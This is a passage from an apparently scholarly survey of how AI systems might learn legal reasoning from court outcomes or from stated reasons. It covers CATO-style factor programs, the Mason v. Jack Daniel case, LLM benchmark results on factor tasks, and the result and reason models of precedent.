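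The study also tested whether language models understood the standard. Nay obtained more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then divided each opinion into steps, each containing a situation, an action, and the court's view of the action (positive, negative or unsure). After the model filtered out opinions it rated unhelpful, just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

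Nay then gave models the situation and the action and asked for the court's view, without training them on the task. He scored only the steps labeled positive or negative, where always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% |

The models could also answer "unsure", which may be how the oldest one scored so far below half.

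The 78% is hard to interpret because the model that achieved it also wrote the test. In Nay's sample record, about a bank's pension plan, one action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments". The words "failed to" nearly reveal the answer, as they did in the employment cases that Watson and colleagues studied. Three of the six situations in Nay's record begin with the plaintiffs' allegations, so some labels may reflect accusations the court had not yet ruled on. Nay called the results provisional and had paralegals checking the labels.

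Nay told the model to drop material such as the discussion of earlier cases, so each record contains the court's verdict on an act and little of the argument for it. This omission is the study's most important detail for the choice between outcomes and reasons, because it means the records are still outcome data, with about seven verdicts per opinion instead of one. Nay proposes using such verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, but the study didn't train a model on them.

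Kolt and colleagues come closer to proposing that AI systems learn from reasons. In a survey that reports no experiment, they treat methods of legal reasoning as a guide for AI systems even where no law applies. These methods include analogy from decided cases and reasoning from general principles such as fairness, in Dworkin's manner. They also include canons of construction, the standard rules that lawyers apply to ambiguous texts, which could help a model interpret the principles its developer wrote for it. In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues thought that AI systems could not yet make the moral judgments that analogy and reasoning from principles require, but expected them to improve.

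Caputo also offers an argument without experiments in an essay he wrote mostly in 2024. He mainly criticizes Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. A principle such as doing what is good for humanity leaves the model to fill in the meaning from its pretraining data. He suggests that members of the public should decide concrete cases under each principle and explain why, and that developers should use those decisions and reasons to guide the model in later cases.

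He builds on a project at the University of Washington, funded by OpenAI, that collects cases for this purpose. The researchers began with real questions, many from a legal advice forum, including one about legal strategy for a mobile game company. They showed legal experts five possible AI responses, ranging from a refusal to specific advice, and asked which they preferred and what would change their minds. For the game company, one answer was finding out that many of the players were children. A language model then used the experts' answers to write variations on each case, for example by changing a person's age. Members of the public rated how well an AI system had responded to these variations.

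When Caputo described the project, which he has since joined, nobody had used the collection to train a language model. A developer who did so would have to choose which parts of it to keep. The public's ratings are outcomes, while the experts' answers are closer to reasons because they identify which changes in the facts should change the response.

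## Programs that reason with factors: HYPO, CATO and their successors

The experts in the University of Washington project said which facts would change their answers. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have collected similar information from published opinions. For each case, they record who won and list the factors, which are recurring kinds of fact that favor one side of a legal claim. To make the list, someone reads the opinion and picks out the facts that the court treated as important. The record therefore contains more than the outcome, but it leaves out most of the court's argument about why those facts are important.

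Much of this work concerns American trade-secret law, which lets a business sue someone who wrongly takes or uses valuable information that it has tried to keep secret. If the defendant bribed an employee to get the information, that is a factor for the plaintiff. If the plaintiff took no security measures, that is a factor for the defendant.

### HYPO

Ashley and Rissland built HYPO, the first of these programs, on the idea that a court decides a case because of some facts and in spite of others (*Compare and Contrast*, 1987). Each decision therefore shows which facts mattered and that those favoring the winner outweighed those favoring the loser. A later court that faces a similar combination has a reason to weigh them the same way.

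HYPO describes cases with dimensions, which work like factors but can vary in strength. The dimension for disclosed secrets applies only if the plaintiff revealed something to outsiders, and the plaintiff's position weakens as the number of outsiders rises. HYPO had 13 dimensions but only 33 cases, too few for a statistical model to learn how much weight to give each dimension.

The program instead ranks precedents by the dimensions they share with the new case. Write N for the new case's dimensions, and A and B for those of two precedents. The first precedent is more on point than the second if

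N ∩ B ⊂ N ∩ A,

which means that it shares everything with the new case that the second one shares, and something more. A precedent that shares three dimensions does not automatically outrank one that shares two, because the two may not be among the three. Many pairs of precedents therefore have no ranking.

HYPO then argues in three steps. It cites a precedent for one side, responds for the other, and offers a rebuttal. Ashley and Rissland demonstrated this on a real dispute. Crown Industries, which made a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, accused a competitor, Kawneer, of taking its secrets. HYPO cited *Midland-Ross* for Kawneer, a case in which the plaintiff lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders. It responded for Crown that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders while Crown had told only a handful, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* had won despite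 6,000 disclosures. It then offered the rebuttal for Kawneer that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret.

HYPO also suggests hypothetical changes to the facts. For example, if the outsiders Crown told had promised secrecy, *Data General* would become the most on-point precedent, and Crown's argument would be much stronger. A dataset of outcomes does not record what would have changed a decision, though a model trained on enough outcomes can estimate it.

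In the real case, the court also relied on *Midland-Ross* when it rejected Crown's claim, which is encouraging but only one example. HYPO sets out the competing arguments and does not predict who will win, because Ashley and Rissland thought that legal problems seldom have one right answer.

### CATO

Vincent Aleven developed the CATO program with Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students to argue from cases. It replaces HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side, and each factor is either present or absent.

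This makes cases easier to code but loses differences of degree. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) gives security measures as an example. HYPO treats them as a scale, while CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took such measures and another for a plaintiff who took none, so a plaintiff with mediocre security may get neither. According to *ANGELIC Secrets* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon), systems of this kind also give every factor the same force.

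CATO's main addition is the factor hierarchy, a diagram that links each factor to broader concerns, and those concerns to the legal issues in the case. Bribery and deception, for instance, both support the conclusion that the defendant used improper means. Suppose a plaintiff who complains of bribery cites a precedent about deception. The defendant can emphasize the difference by pointing out that nobody was deceived in the current case. The plaintiff can downplay it by moving up a level in the hierarchy, where both cases involve improper means. CATO generates both kinds of argument. Ashley and Aleven (1997) explain in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* that the program also blocks an interpretation that other factors strongly contradict.

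In *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Aleven and Ashley (1995) tested an early version of CATO with 17 first-semester law students. Seven used CATO with Ashley as their tutor, and ten had ordinary classes. On the argument questions in the final test, the CATO group averaged 41% of the available marks and the other group 46%, while CATO's own answers earned 78%. CATO therefore did not help students more than ordinary classes did.

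AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, a summary of another evaluation, reports that CATO's answers were among the best in the class on a blind-graded argument test, but its memos were below average. These results suggest that a program can find good arguments by comparing lists of factors, with little knowledge of why the factors matter. Writing a good memo probably takes more of that knowledge, which Aleven and Ashley acknowledge CATO lacks.

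### A recipe for lemonade

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a decision of the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals, shows how the method works on a full case. Tony Mason ran a restaurant and lounge in Huntsville, where he sold a drink he called Lynchburg Lemonade, made of Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix, and 7-Up. He told only his bartenders the recipe, and they mixed the drink in the back. In 1982 Winston Randle, a sales representative for the distillery, tried the drink and learned the recipe. Mason testified that he had revealed part of it because Randle promised to use him and his band in the advertising. About a year later the distillery was developing a national promotion for the drink that did not involve Mason.

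Bench-Capon codes *Mason* with five factors. The table compares them with the factors he assigns to two earlier cases, *Laser Industries v. Eder Instrument* (1983) and *Sandlin v. Johnson* (1945).

| Factor | Side it favors | *Mason* | *Laser* | *Sandlin* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No |
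| Plaintiff's product was unique | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Plaintiff restricted what outsiders could disclose | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No |
| Defendant's product was identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No |
| Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others could work the information out from the product | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | No | Yes | Yes |
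| Winner | | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Defendant |

Suppose the court has not yet decided *Mason*. Mason's lawyer cites *Laser* because the plaintiff in that case won despite also having disclosed the information in negotiations. As in *Mason*, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential.

The distillery's lawyer can distinguish *Laser* with any factor that makes Mason's case weaker. The best one is that other people could work out Mason's recipe, since a witness testified that he could duplicate the drink after tasting it. The *Laser* plaintiff also had restrictions on outsiders and an identical rival product, two advantages that Mason lacks. The lawyer can then cite *Sandlin* as a counterexample. *Sandlin* and *Laser* each share three factors with *Mason*, but not the same three, so neither precedent is more on point.

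Mason's lawyer uses the hierarchy for the rebuttal. In Bench-Capon's version, the ease of working out the recipe supports the conclusion that people could obtain the information elsewhere, and the uniqueness of the product counts against it. The lawyer can argue that the two cancel out, because other bartenders could perhaps have copied the drink but no other bar sold it. The lawyer can also easily downplay the missing restrictions on outsiders, which mattered in *Laser* because that plaintiff had disclosed its information to outsiders. In this coding, Mason had not. *Sandlin* is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because its coding does not include the factor that the defendant knew the information was confidential.

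The distillery's lawyer would keep the comparison specific and emphasize that nothing in *Laser* suggested a competitor could work out the secret on his own. The hierarchy supplies both arguments, but it doesn't determine which should persuade the court.

In the real case, the jury found for Mason but awarded him one dollar. On appeal, the court weighed six considerations from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. It called the evidence of easy duplication "a strong factor against" Mason, but held that this had to be weighed with the evidence in his favor.

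Bench-Capon concludes from this passage that security measures can outweigh easy duplication without any help from uniqueness, which the court didn't mention at that point. If he is right, *Mason* also helps plaintiffs whose products are not unique. (Which of the winner's factors a precedent depends on is a central question in John Horty's formal models of precedent.)

His reading is plausible, but it goes beyond the opinion. The court had already noted that nobody else seemed to sell the drink, and it wanted all the evidence weighed together. It decided only that Mason had a "scintilla" of evidence for a trade secret, enough to let a jury consider his claim, and it sent the case back because the jury should have been allowed to consider punitive damages. The label "plaintiff won" omits all of this. The court also weighed how little effort Mason had spent on the recipe, which he seems to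 have invented one evening to ease a sore throat, and none of CATO's 26 factors covers that.

### Reusing a court's explanation

Karl Branting's GREBE (1991) kept more of the courts' reasoning. It dealt with Texas workers' compensation, where a court may have to decide whether an injured employee was acting in the course of employment. For each precedent, GREBE stored the facts as a network of relationships, such as who sent whom where, and why. It also stored which facts the court had relied on for each legal conclusion. To analyze a new case, the program searched for matching relationships and reused the relevant part of the court's explanation, combining it with legal rules and parts of other precedents.

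The passage on temptation in *Marsh v. Pell*, for example, could help in a later case, even one where the adviser had a good defence on some other point. Coding the whole of *Marsh* as a win for Marsh does not separate the two questions.

Bench-Capon makes the same point about *Mason*. The distillery's alleged wrong was a breach of confidence, but the court's treatment of easy duplication is just as relevant to a plaintiff whose secret leaked through bribery. A program that compares whole cases treats the difference in wrongdoing as a reason to reject the precedent, while one that compares them issue by issue ignores it when deciding whether the information was a trade secret.

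### From arguments to predictions

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley used issues to turn factor-based argument into prediction. Their program, IBP (Issue-Based Prediction, 2003), breaks a trade-secret claim into questions that the law itself supplies. In the slightly different version that Bench-Capon uses, the plaintiff must show

(valuable AND kept secret) AND used AND (breach of confidence OR improper means).

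IBP assigns each factor to one or more issues. If all the factors on an issue favor one side, that side wins the issue. If the factors conflict, the program searches for earlier cases with the same conflict and follows them if their outcomes agree. If the outcomes differ, it tries to explain away the exceptions by finding strong factors in them that the new case lacks. The top-level rules then combine the results for each issue into a prediction.

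In Bench-Capon's coding, *Mason* has two contested issues. The first is whether there was a confidential relationship, since Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations but Randle knew it was confidential. *Laser* has the same conflict, and the plaintiff won. The second is whether the information was valuable, since Mason took security measures but the recipe was easy to duplicate. *Sandlin* has that conflict and the defendant won, which looks bad for Mason, but the defendant may have won on confidentiality, and Bench-Capon uses the case as a precedent on that issue. Readers can usually learn which issue the plaintiff lost from the opinion, but not from the outcome alone.

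Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on more than 180 trade-secret cases, and it predicted about 91% of the outcomes correctly. It was significantly more accurate than predictions based on HYPO's and CATO's ways of ranking precedents, and more accurate than several standard learning algorithms that used the factors but had no model of the issues. Accuracy fell when they removed either the issue model or the precedents.

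Bench-Capon gives a mathematical reason why issues help. Twenty-six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 2²⁶ (about 67 million) ways, more than any collection of precedents could cover. In his tree of issues, each question depends directly on at most five factors or smaller issues, so it has at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. He estimates that fewer than 150 well-chosen precedents could settle every question in the tree.

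He admits that this is optimistic, because it assumes that the law stays the same, that courts decide consistently, and that everyone agrees when a factor is present. It is still a good argument for combining reasons with outcomes, because the legal rules break the problem into small questions, and a learner can answer each one from a modest number of decisions.

Matthias Grabmair's VJAP (2017) added the purposes behind the factors. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes it as linking factors to values so that it can reason about how competing policies balance. For example, secret-keeping measures strengthen the owner's claim to property in the information, while public disclosure weakens that claim. VJAP compares the balance in a new case with the balances that earlier courts struck, so a precedent can be relevant even when it shares few factors with the new case. VJAP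 learned from past outcomes how strongly each fact affects each value, but Grabmair had to choose the values, so the program depends on a theory of what trade-secret law is for.

### The cost of coding, and who chooses the factors

A factor-based program needs someone to read every opinion and decide which factors are present. In 1987, Ashley and Rissland listed building and maintaining an index of these factors among the method's drawbacks. CATO's database contained 45 cases in 1995, and IBP's just over 180. By comparison, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's Supreme Court model had about 28,000 outcomes to learn from.

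Hand coding may also make the predictions look better than they are, because coders who work from an opinion can usually see who won. IBP reached 91% accuracy after a person had done some of the hardest work, assigning the factors. Ashley and Brüninghaus published a program in 2009 that assigned them automatically from text, but that step was much less reliable than IBP's predictions.

Later methods reduced the labor of annotating cases. Westermann and Benyekhlef cite a project by Branting and colleagues that produced about 16,000 annotated cases by projection, in which software extends people's annotations of a small sample to similar text in other decisions. But in Westermann and Benyekhlef's own research on landlord-tenant disputes, a machine-learning model had difficulty predicting new cases from annotated factors. Factors help a model only if they cover the facts that judges respond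 to.

The choice of factors is also a legal judgment. Aleven and Ashley acknowledge that lawyers use no fixed vocabulary of factors and can invent their own terms for the facts that matter. According to AcaWiki, the evaluation it summarizes doesn't explain how CATO's hierarchy came about. While working on an example, Bench-Capon changed his own version to place security measures under the value of the information as well as under its secrecy, because otherwise his hypothetical plaintiff could not answer the point about easy duplication. He thinks *Mason* supports the change, though the Restatement lists secrecy measures and value as separate considerations.

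Supporters of outcome training can argue that a fixed list of factors prevents a program from discovering anything its designers missed, and Oliphant did find his pattern by ignoring the opinions. But developers can also revise a list by reading more opinions. The developers of JusticeBot, a tool that helps people in Quebec understand their housing rights, found that judges in bedbug cases ask whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated, neither of which the legislation mentions. A lawyer can also read a list and object to what is wrong with it, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

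### Testing language models on factors

Language models could take over much of the coding and the arguing, if they can handle factors reliably. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested the arguing. They generated pairs of artificial trade-secret cases from CATO's factors, with four factors in each case, and used a conventional program to compute the correct answers. There were three tasks, with 253 test items each:

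1. **Find the distinctions.** The model lists every factor that makes the precedent a poor match: those that favored the precedent's winner and are missing from the new case, and those that favor the precedent's loser and appear only in the new case.
2. **Analyze one distinction.** The model receives the hierarchy and decides whether a lawyer could emphasize the distinction and whether a lawyer could downplay it. A lawyer can emphasize it if it supports a concern that nothing in the other case supports, and downplay it if something else in the other case supports a concern it bears on.
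3. **Find all the significant distinctions.** These are the ones that a lawyer can emphasize and the other side can't downplay. The model gets credit only if its whole list is correct.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
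| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

Strict scoring explains some of the fall on the third task, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong, but it probably does not explain all of it. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each distinction with the 92% accuracy it had on the second task, and its errors were independent, it would get at least half the lists right, but it got fewer than a quarter right. However, the researchers tailored the test cases to each task, so the single distinctions in the second task may have been easier to judge.

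For example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly classified an identical product as a significant distinction because nothing in the precedent seemed to support the same issue. The model had found the right fact but missed that the precedent included invasive techniques for obtaining the information, which support that issue through a different branch of the hierarchy.

The title refers to the finding that models often wrote more reasoning when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens on its right answers in both harder tasks. The pattern also doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, since difficult questions tend to produce both. Results for the two versions of Qwen suggest that reasoning helps, because the one that reasons before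 answering did far better.

These models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are little evidence of what language models can do now. The test also measures how well a model applies a set of formal rules, and a good lawyer might disagree with some of the answers those rules produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training designed for legal reasoning might help, because developers mostly train reasoning models on mathematics and logic, but they did not test this.

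In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) studied whether language models already pick up factors from ordinary training on text. They looked for all 26 CATO factors inside three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B). They had a language model write short passages about business disputes, and kept 6,992 that expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. A person checked 220 of these and agreed with the labels on 217.

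The researchers then fed the passages to the three models and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the factor was present. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

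A classifier that only counted words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so this result is not strong evidence that the models have learned the legal concepts. The activations may reflect only the typical vocabulary of each factor. Zhang and Ashley recommend a better test, which would use passages that describe legally different facts in the same words.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. At the middle layer they tested, the best single feature for each factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and the best five gave about 0.99. Five features picked at random gave between 0.53 and 0.58. Information about a factor is thus fairly concentrated in a few features, which a developer could inspect.

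In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of two factors: that someone could reverse-engineer the information, and that the defendant did. The difference matters in a case like *Mason*. A skilled bartender could perhaps have worked out the recipe, which counted against Mason but did not defeat him. The distillery would have had a much better defence if it had worked out the recipe independently. A model that confuses the two factors could wrongly conclude that the distillery had done so. Zhang and Ashley didn't test whether the models rely on these features when they reason about a case. They suggest testing this by suppressing or amplifying a feature and checking whether the model's answer changes.

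## What a stated reason adds to a precedent: the result model and the reason model

A precedent binds a later court when the two cases count as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists how to decide whether they do among the main philosophical problems about precedent. Researchers in law and artificial intelligence have answered this question exactly, using factors. Of their two best-known models, the result model uses only the precedent's facts and outcome, while the reason model also uses the court's stated reason. Comparing them shows what the reason adds.

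The reason model grew out of an argument in legal philosophy. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argued that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty (2011) sought the logic of this constraint in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012), by Horty and Bench-Capon, gives a precise version that builds on earlier factor-based research, and Horty (2025) develops the theory at book length.

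### The two definitions

Let P be the set of factors that favored the winner of the precedent, and D the set that favored the loser. Let P′ and D′ be the factors in a new case that favor those same two sides. In the result model, the side that won the precedent must also win the new case if

P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.

The new case must have every factor that helped the precedent's winner, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. It is then at least as strong for the winner's side as the precedent was. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning.

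In the reason model, the court also states a reason R, which contains some or all of the factors in P. By deciding as it did, the court ranked R above everything on the other side, or D < R. Any set of factors that includes R then also outranks any set contained in D. A later court may not make a decision that implies the opposite ranking. If the existing precedents don't conflict, the side that won the precedent must win whenever

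R ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.

The only change is that R replaces P. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the result model as the special case in which the reason contains all the winner's factors. Since R is never larger than P, the reason model binds every case that the result model binds, and often more.

### A worked example

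Suppose a company sues a competitor for taking a trade secret. The competitor got the secret by deception (p1), and the company's product was unique (p2), but the company had disclosed the secret to some outsiders (d1). The company wins, and the court gives p1 as its reason, explaining that the deception was enough to outweigh the disclosure.

A second case involves deception and disclosure, but the product is not unique. Under the result model, either side may win. A win for the defendant would imply {p1} < {d1}, while the precedent implies only {d1} < {p1, p2}. Both can be true, because deception may outweigh disclosure only when the product is also unique. Under the reason model, however, the precedent implies {d1} < {p1}. A win for the defendant would contradict this, so the plaintiff must win.

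In a third case, other people could also work out the secret from the product (d2). Under both models, the court can decide this case either way, because the first court never weighed deception against disclosure and easy copying together.

The table also includes a third approach, the strict model, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) mentions. In that model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case, regardless of what else is present.

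| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model, reason is p1 | Reason model, reason is p1 and p2 | Strict model, reason is p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, d1 | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| p1, d1 | Open | Plaintiff | Open | Plaintiff |
| p1, d1, d2 | Open | Open | Open | Plaintiff |

If the first court had relied on deception and uniqueness together, the result model and the reason model would agree in every row. The strict model does not allow distinguishing, since the third court could not use d2 to reach a different result.

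Even where the reason model leaves the outcome open, it limits the reasons the court may give. The third court can rule for the defendant because of d2, or because of d1 and d2 together, but not because of d1 alone, since that would imply {p1} < {d1}.

This is close to the ordinary account of distinguishing, in which a later court may narrow an earlier rule if the earlier case still comes out the same way. In the third case, the court can narrow "deception wins" to "deception wins unless the product is easy to copy", because the first plaintiff still wins. Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that a formal version of this account is equivalent to the reason model.

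But the equivalence holds only if the exceptions are factors that favor the other side. Suppose the second court could narrow the rule to "deception wins if the product is unique". The first plaintiff would still win, but the second could lose, and the first court's statement that deception was enough would have made no difference. Whether the reason model describes real courts therefore depends partly on whether they accept the mere absence of a helpful fact as a ground for distinguishing a precedent. Lawyers often argue this way, as the distillery's lawyer could in *Mason* by pointing to advantages that the *Laser* plaintiff had and Mason lacked.

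### How much a reason adds

One rough measure is the number of possible cases that a precedent binds. CATO's list has 13 factors for each side. Under the result model, the precedent with p1, p2 and d1 binds every combination in which p1 and p2 are present and no defendant factor other than d1 is. The plaintiff's other 11 factors and d1 can each be present or absent, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. If the reason is p1 alone, p2 can also be present or absent, and the number rises to 8,192. In general it is

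2^(13 − |R| + |D|),

where |R| and |D| are the numbers of factors in the reason and on the losing side. Each factor that the court leaves out of its reason doubles the number. A court that relies on one of the winner's five factors binds sixteen times as many combinations as a court that relies on all five. Many of these combinations will never occur, so the count says little about how many real disputes a reason would settle.

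The formula gives a precise form to Schauer's point that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports.

Liu and colleagues describe the difference in a way that is easier to apply to machine learning. They translate each precedent into a requirement on a classifier, a function that assigns an outcome to every set of factors. Under the result model, the classifier must assign the court's outcome to the actual facts, p1, p2 and d1. Under the reason model, it must assign that outcome to p1 and d1 alone. Strengthening a side's case must also never change its win into a loss, so a classifier that meets the reason model's requirement also assigns the court's outcome to the actual facts.

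In this translation, a stated reason has the same effect as the outcome of a hypothetical case in which the winner had only the factors in the reason. Goodhart's method of striking out the facts the judge treated as immaterial produces the same hypothetical case. A model trained on outcomes could learn the same thing if a court decided a case with only p1 and d1. A developer who trusts the stated reason can add the hypothetical case to the training data without waiting for a real one.

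Identifying the reason for a decision takes very little information. Two winning factors allow three possible reasons, so identifying the right one takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With all 13 plaintiff factors present, it would take at most 13 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in a full opinion. This favors extracting the reason from an opinion over training a model to imitate the whole text.

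But the reason model leaves out the court's argument for ranking deception above disclosure. If the court had explained that a deceiver should not profit from the victim's carelessness, a reader would have some guidance on the third case, where the model gives none.

### Finding the reason in an opinion

The definitions assume that the court has stated a definite R, and courts rarely do. Bench-Capon's reading of *Mason*, for instance, relies on the court not having mentioned uniqueness. On that reading, *Mason* supports a later plaintiff who took security measures without having a unique product, though only under the reason model and not the result model. However, a judge can omit a fact without considering it irrelevant.

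The analyst also has to record a separate R for each issue, because a single reason for the whole decision would be too coarse. Mason's security measures could have been the reason his recipe was a trade secret, but they could not alone have been the reason he won, because he had no claim without some wrongdoing by the defendant.

When the reason is unclear, an analyst can include all the winner's factors in R, which gives the result model. This loses whatever the court did say, but avoids binding later courts to a comparison the first court may not have made.

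Later courts also restate the reasons of earlier ones. A court that wants to rule for the defendant in the second case might say that the first plaintiff actually won because of both deception and uniqueness. If courts accept this, the reason changes from p1 to p1 and p2, and the precedent no longer settles the second case. But the restated reason can't include a factor that was absent from the precedent, so unless later courts overrule the case, they can't weaken its constraint below what the result model gives. A learner should probably treat the outcome of a precedent as firm and the stated reason as strong evidence to revise when later courts describe the case differently.

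### From facts to factors

Both models assume that someone has already decided which factors are present. For example, Mason told his recipe only to his bartenders, and a court has to decide whether that counts as a security measure before weighing it against other factors. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) argue in *Precedential Constraint* that precedents constrain this step too. They distinguish precedents that divide a type of claim into issues, precedents that settle conflicts between factors, and "ascription precedents", which govern the step from facts to factors.

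Their reply makes the theory more realistic but also makes the court's explanation more important. If a plaintiff with weak security loses, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the court found no real security measures or found some but decided that the other side's factors outweighed them. Those two rulings would affect different later cases.

Researchers also disagree about whether a court's intermediate conclusions should bind. A court may conclude from deception that there were "improper means", and from that conclude that the plaintiff should win. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports Canavotto and Horty's finding that adding such steps to the model makes some open cases bound and some bound cases open. He concludes that the steps should help explain a decision but should not constrain outcomes. He has also objected that models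 with these steps don't account for how strongly the facts establish each one. For example, outright deception might establish improper means more firmly than a milder trick. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, defend one family of such models against his criticisms. The dispute bears on whether developers should have a model learn the court's intermediate conclusions as rules or only as explanations.

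### Precedents that conflict

The reason model, as defined so far, also assumes that past decisions are consistent with each other, which Canavotto calls unrealistic in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. If the precedents already conflict, a rule requiring the whole collection to stay consistent forbids every possible decision.

Her example has the same structure as the trade-secret cases above. One court rules for the plaintiff in a case with factors p1, p2 and d1, and gives p1 as its reason. Another rules for the defendant in a case with p1, d1 and d2, and gives d1 as its reason. The first decision ranks p1 above d1, and the second reverses that ranking. The decisions would not conflict under the result model, because their outcomes imply only {d1} < {p1, p2} and {p1} < {d1, d2}. The contradiction comes entirely from the second court's careless choice of reason.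 Training on reasons can therefore introduce errors that are absent from the outcomes.

Canavotto studies a repair that Horty had suggested, in which a court need only avoid adding new inconsistencies. If inc(Γ) is the set of conflicting rankings in a collection of cases Γ, the court may add a decision c when

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

If a new case has all four factors, the court may rule for the defendant because of d1 and d2 together, or for the plaintiff because of p1 and p2 together, but may not rely on d1 alone or p1 alone. Canavotto proves that under this rule a court always has at least one permitted decision and never has to decide for both sides. She also found a way to check a decision with at most two comparisons per precedent, whereas a direct check with CATO's factors would cover 2²⁶ pairs of opposing reasons.

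Her proof shows that courts can work with conflicting precedents, but not how common the conflicts are. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) measured consistency in several datasets by treating each training example as a precedent. They used the result model because an ordinary training example has features and a label but no stated reason. They counted an example as consistent if no other example required the opposite label.

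One dataset recorded whether 5,873 people in Florida committed another offense within two years of an arrest. Only 8% of the examples were consistent, mostly because of a few unusual people. For example, a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offenses did not reoffend, so under the result model thousands of people with lower apparent risk should not have reoffended either, but 1,765 of them did. The data became fully consistent when the researchers kept only age and prior offenses and replaced the real outcomes with labels from a short rule. One would expect this, because labels from a suitable rule follow a pattern, while people who reoffend are not following precedent.

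The model also did badly when a feature favored different results in different cases. In artificial data about a welfare benefit for hospital visits, living far from the hospital helped some applicants and hurt others, depending on whether the patient stayed overnight. In a simplified version built around such features, only about two thirds of the examples were consistent. When the researchers kept only features that each always favored one result, and adjusted the labeling rule to match, consistency rose to 100%. A legal fact that helps a plaintiff in one setting and hurts the plaintiff in another would cause the same problem, even if the court stated its reasons carefully.

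Missing information can make a consistent decision-maker look inconsistent. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024) examined the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Using personal details and criminal histories collected by journalists, it found that at most 14% of the program's risk scores were consistent. This is probably because COMPAS also used information missing from the dataset, such as drug problems and employment history. The program's recommended levels of supervision, which depend mainly on its risk scores, were up to 100% consistent with those scores. Similarly, a judge who always gives weight to a witness's manner but never mentions it in an opinion could appear just as inconsistent under a model trained on the published facts.

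## Can a learner recover the rule from outcomes alone?

Many rules fit the same list of outcomes, but a learner might still settle on the right one. This is hard to check with real cases, because nobody can look up the rule the judges followed. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, got around the problem by inventing a rule, generating cases from it, and testing whether a neural network could recover it. (Lawyers call a concept open-textured when nobody can settle all its boundaries in advance.)

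### An invented benefit

The rule concerns a fictional benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
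5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond that if the spouse is an out-patient.

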